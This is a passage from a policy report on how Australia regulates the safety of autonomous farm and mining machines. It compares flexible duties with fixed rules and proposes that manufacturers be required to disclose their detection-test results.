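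These figures also do not show how many organisations would comply with a compulsory rule. Some companies break laws too, especially if they doubt that anyone will check. A fair comparison would take similar manufacturers, make testing compulsory for some, and have inspectors examine the test records of both groups. Asking the companies whether they had tested would be less reliable, because those legally required to test would have more reason to say yes.

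In a 2024 survey by Grain Producers Australia, growers were enthusiastic about automation but reported "uncertainty about safety responsibilities" (Trade Farm Machinery, 2025). The code had been available for three years by then and has a section on those responsibilities. Either many growers had not read that section, or it was not clear enough.

### Flexible duties or fixed rules

The senior mines inspector in Western Australia has a good argument for letting mines choose their own precautions. A speed that is safe on a level wet road can be far too fast on a muddy ramp, and a fixed limit low enough for the ramp would needlessly slow every truck on the level road. A general duty also covers hazards that nobody listed, such as a moth in front of a tractor's lamps. The Danish barrel experiment also exposed a weakness in fixed tests.

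The federal government uses a similar argument for AI as a whole. Its plan relies on regulators' existing expertise and promises targeted laws where necessary. This follows advice from the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, according to Information Age's *National AI plan takes light touch regulatory approach*. MinterEllison thought the plan's light touch seemed designed to speed up investment. For a small Australian manufacturer of weeding robots, this approach would be cheaper than an outside assessment like the one the EU will require.

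Supporters of firmer law argue that flexibility leaves too much to the company that wants to sell or run the machine. They include the Queensland union representative who wants the state's mining act updated for autonomous machines. Greens Senator David Shoebridge told Australian Mining Review that Australians deserve "real protections, not glib assurances" about existing laws. In its own 2024 paper, the department argued in more detail that liability and litigation change an industry's habits slowly and only after people have been harmed, and that people sometimes cannot realistically negotiate their own safety. A farm worker near a driverless sprayer, for example, has no way to tell whether its detector works in dust.

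The inspector's argument counts against fixed speeds and fixed test objects, but much less against a rule that manufacturers disclose their test results. Australia could require every manufacturer to tell buyers and regulators which weather, light and ground it tested in, how many approaches it made, and how many people or dummies the machine failed to detect. The manufacturer would still choose the tests, but a buyer could see, for example, whether it had tested the machine on wet soil. The 2024 guardrails came close to this with their requirements for records and outside assessment, though they would have needed more detail for machines.

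A minister could introduce such a rule without an AI Act, by approving a revised farm code that specified everything the test report must contain. People who know both the machines and the networks in them would have to write the revision, and small manufacturers would need time to collect the results. The rule would help only if someone read the reports. A grower might reasonably leave reading them to an insurer or a dealer, but a state regulator would have to hire or borrow people who could tell a demanding test from an easy one.
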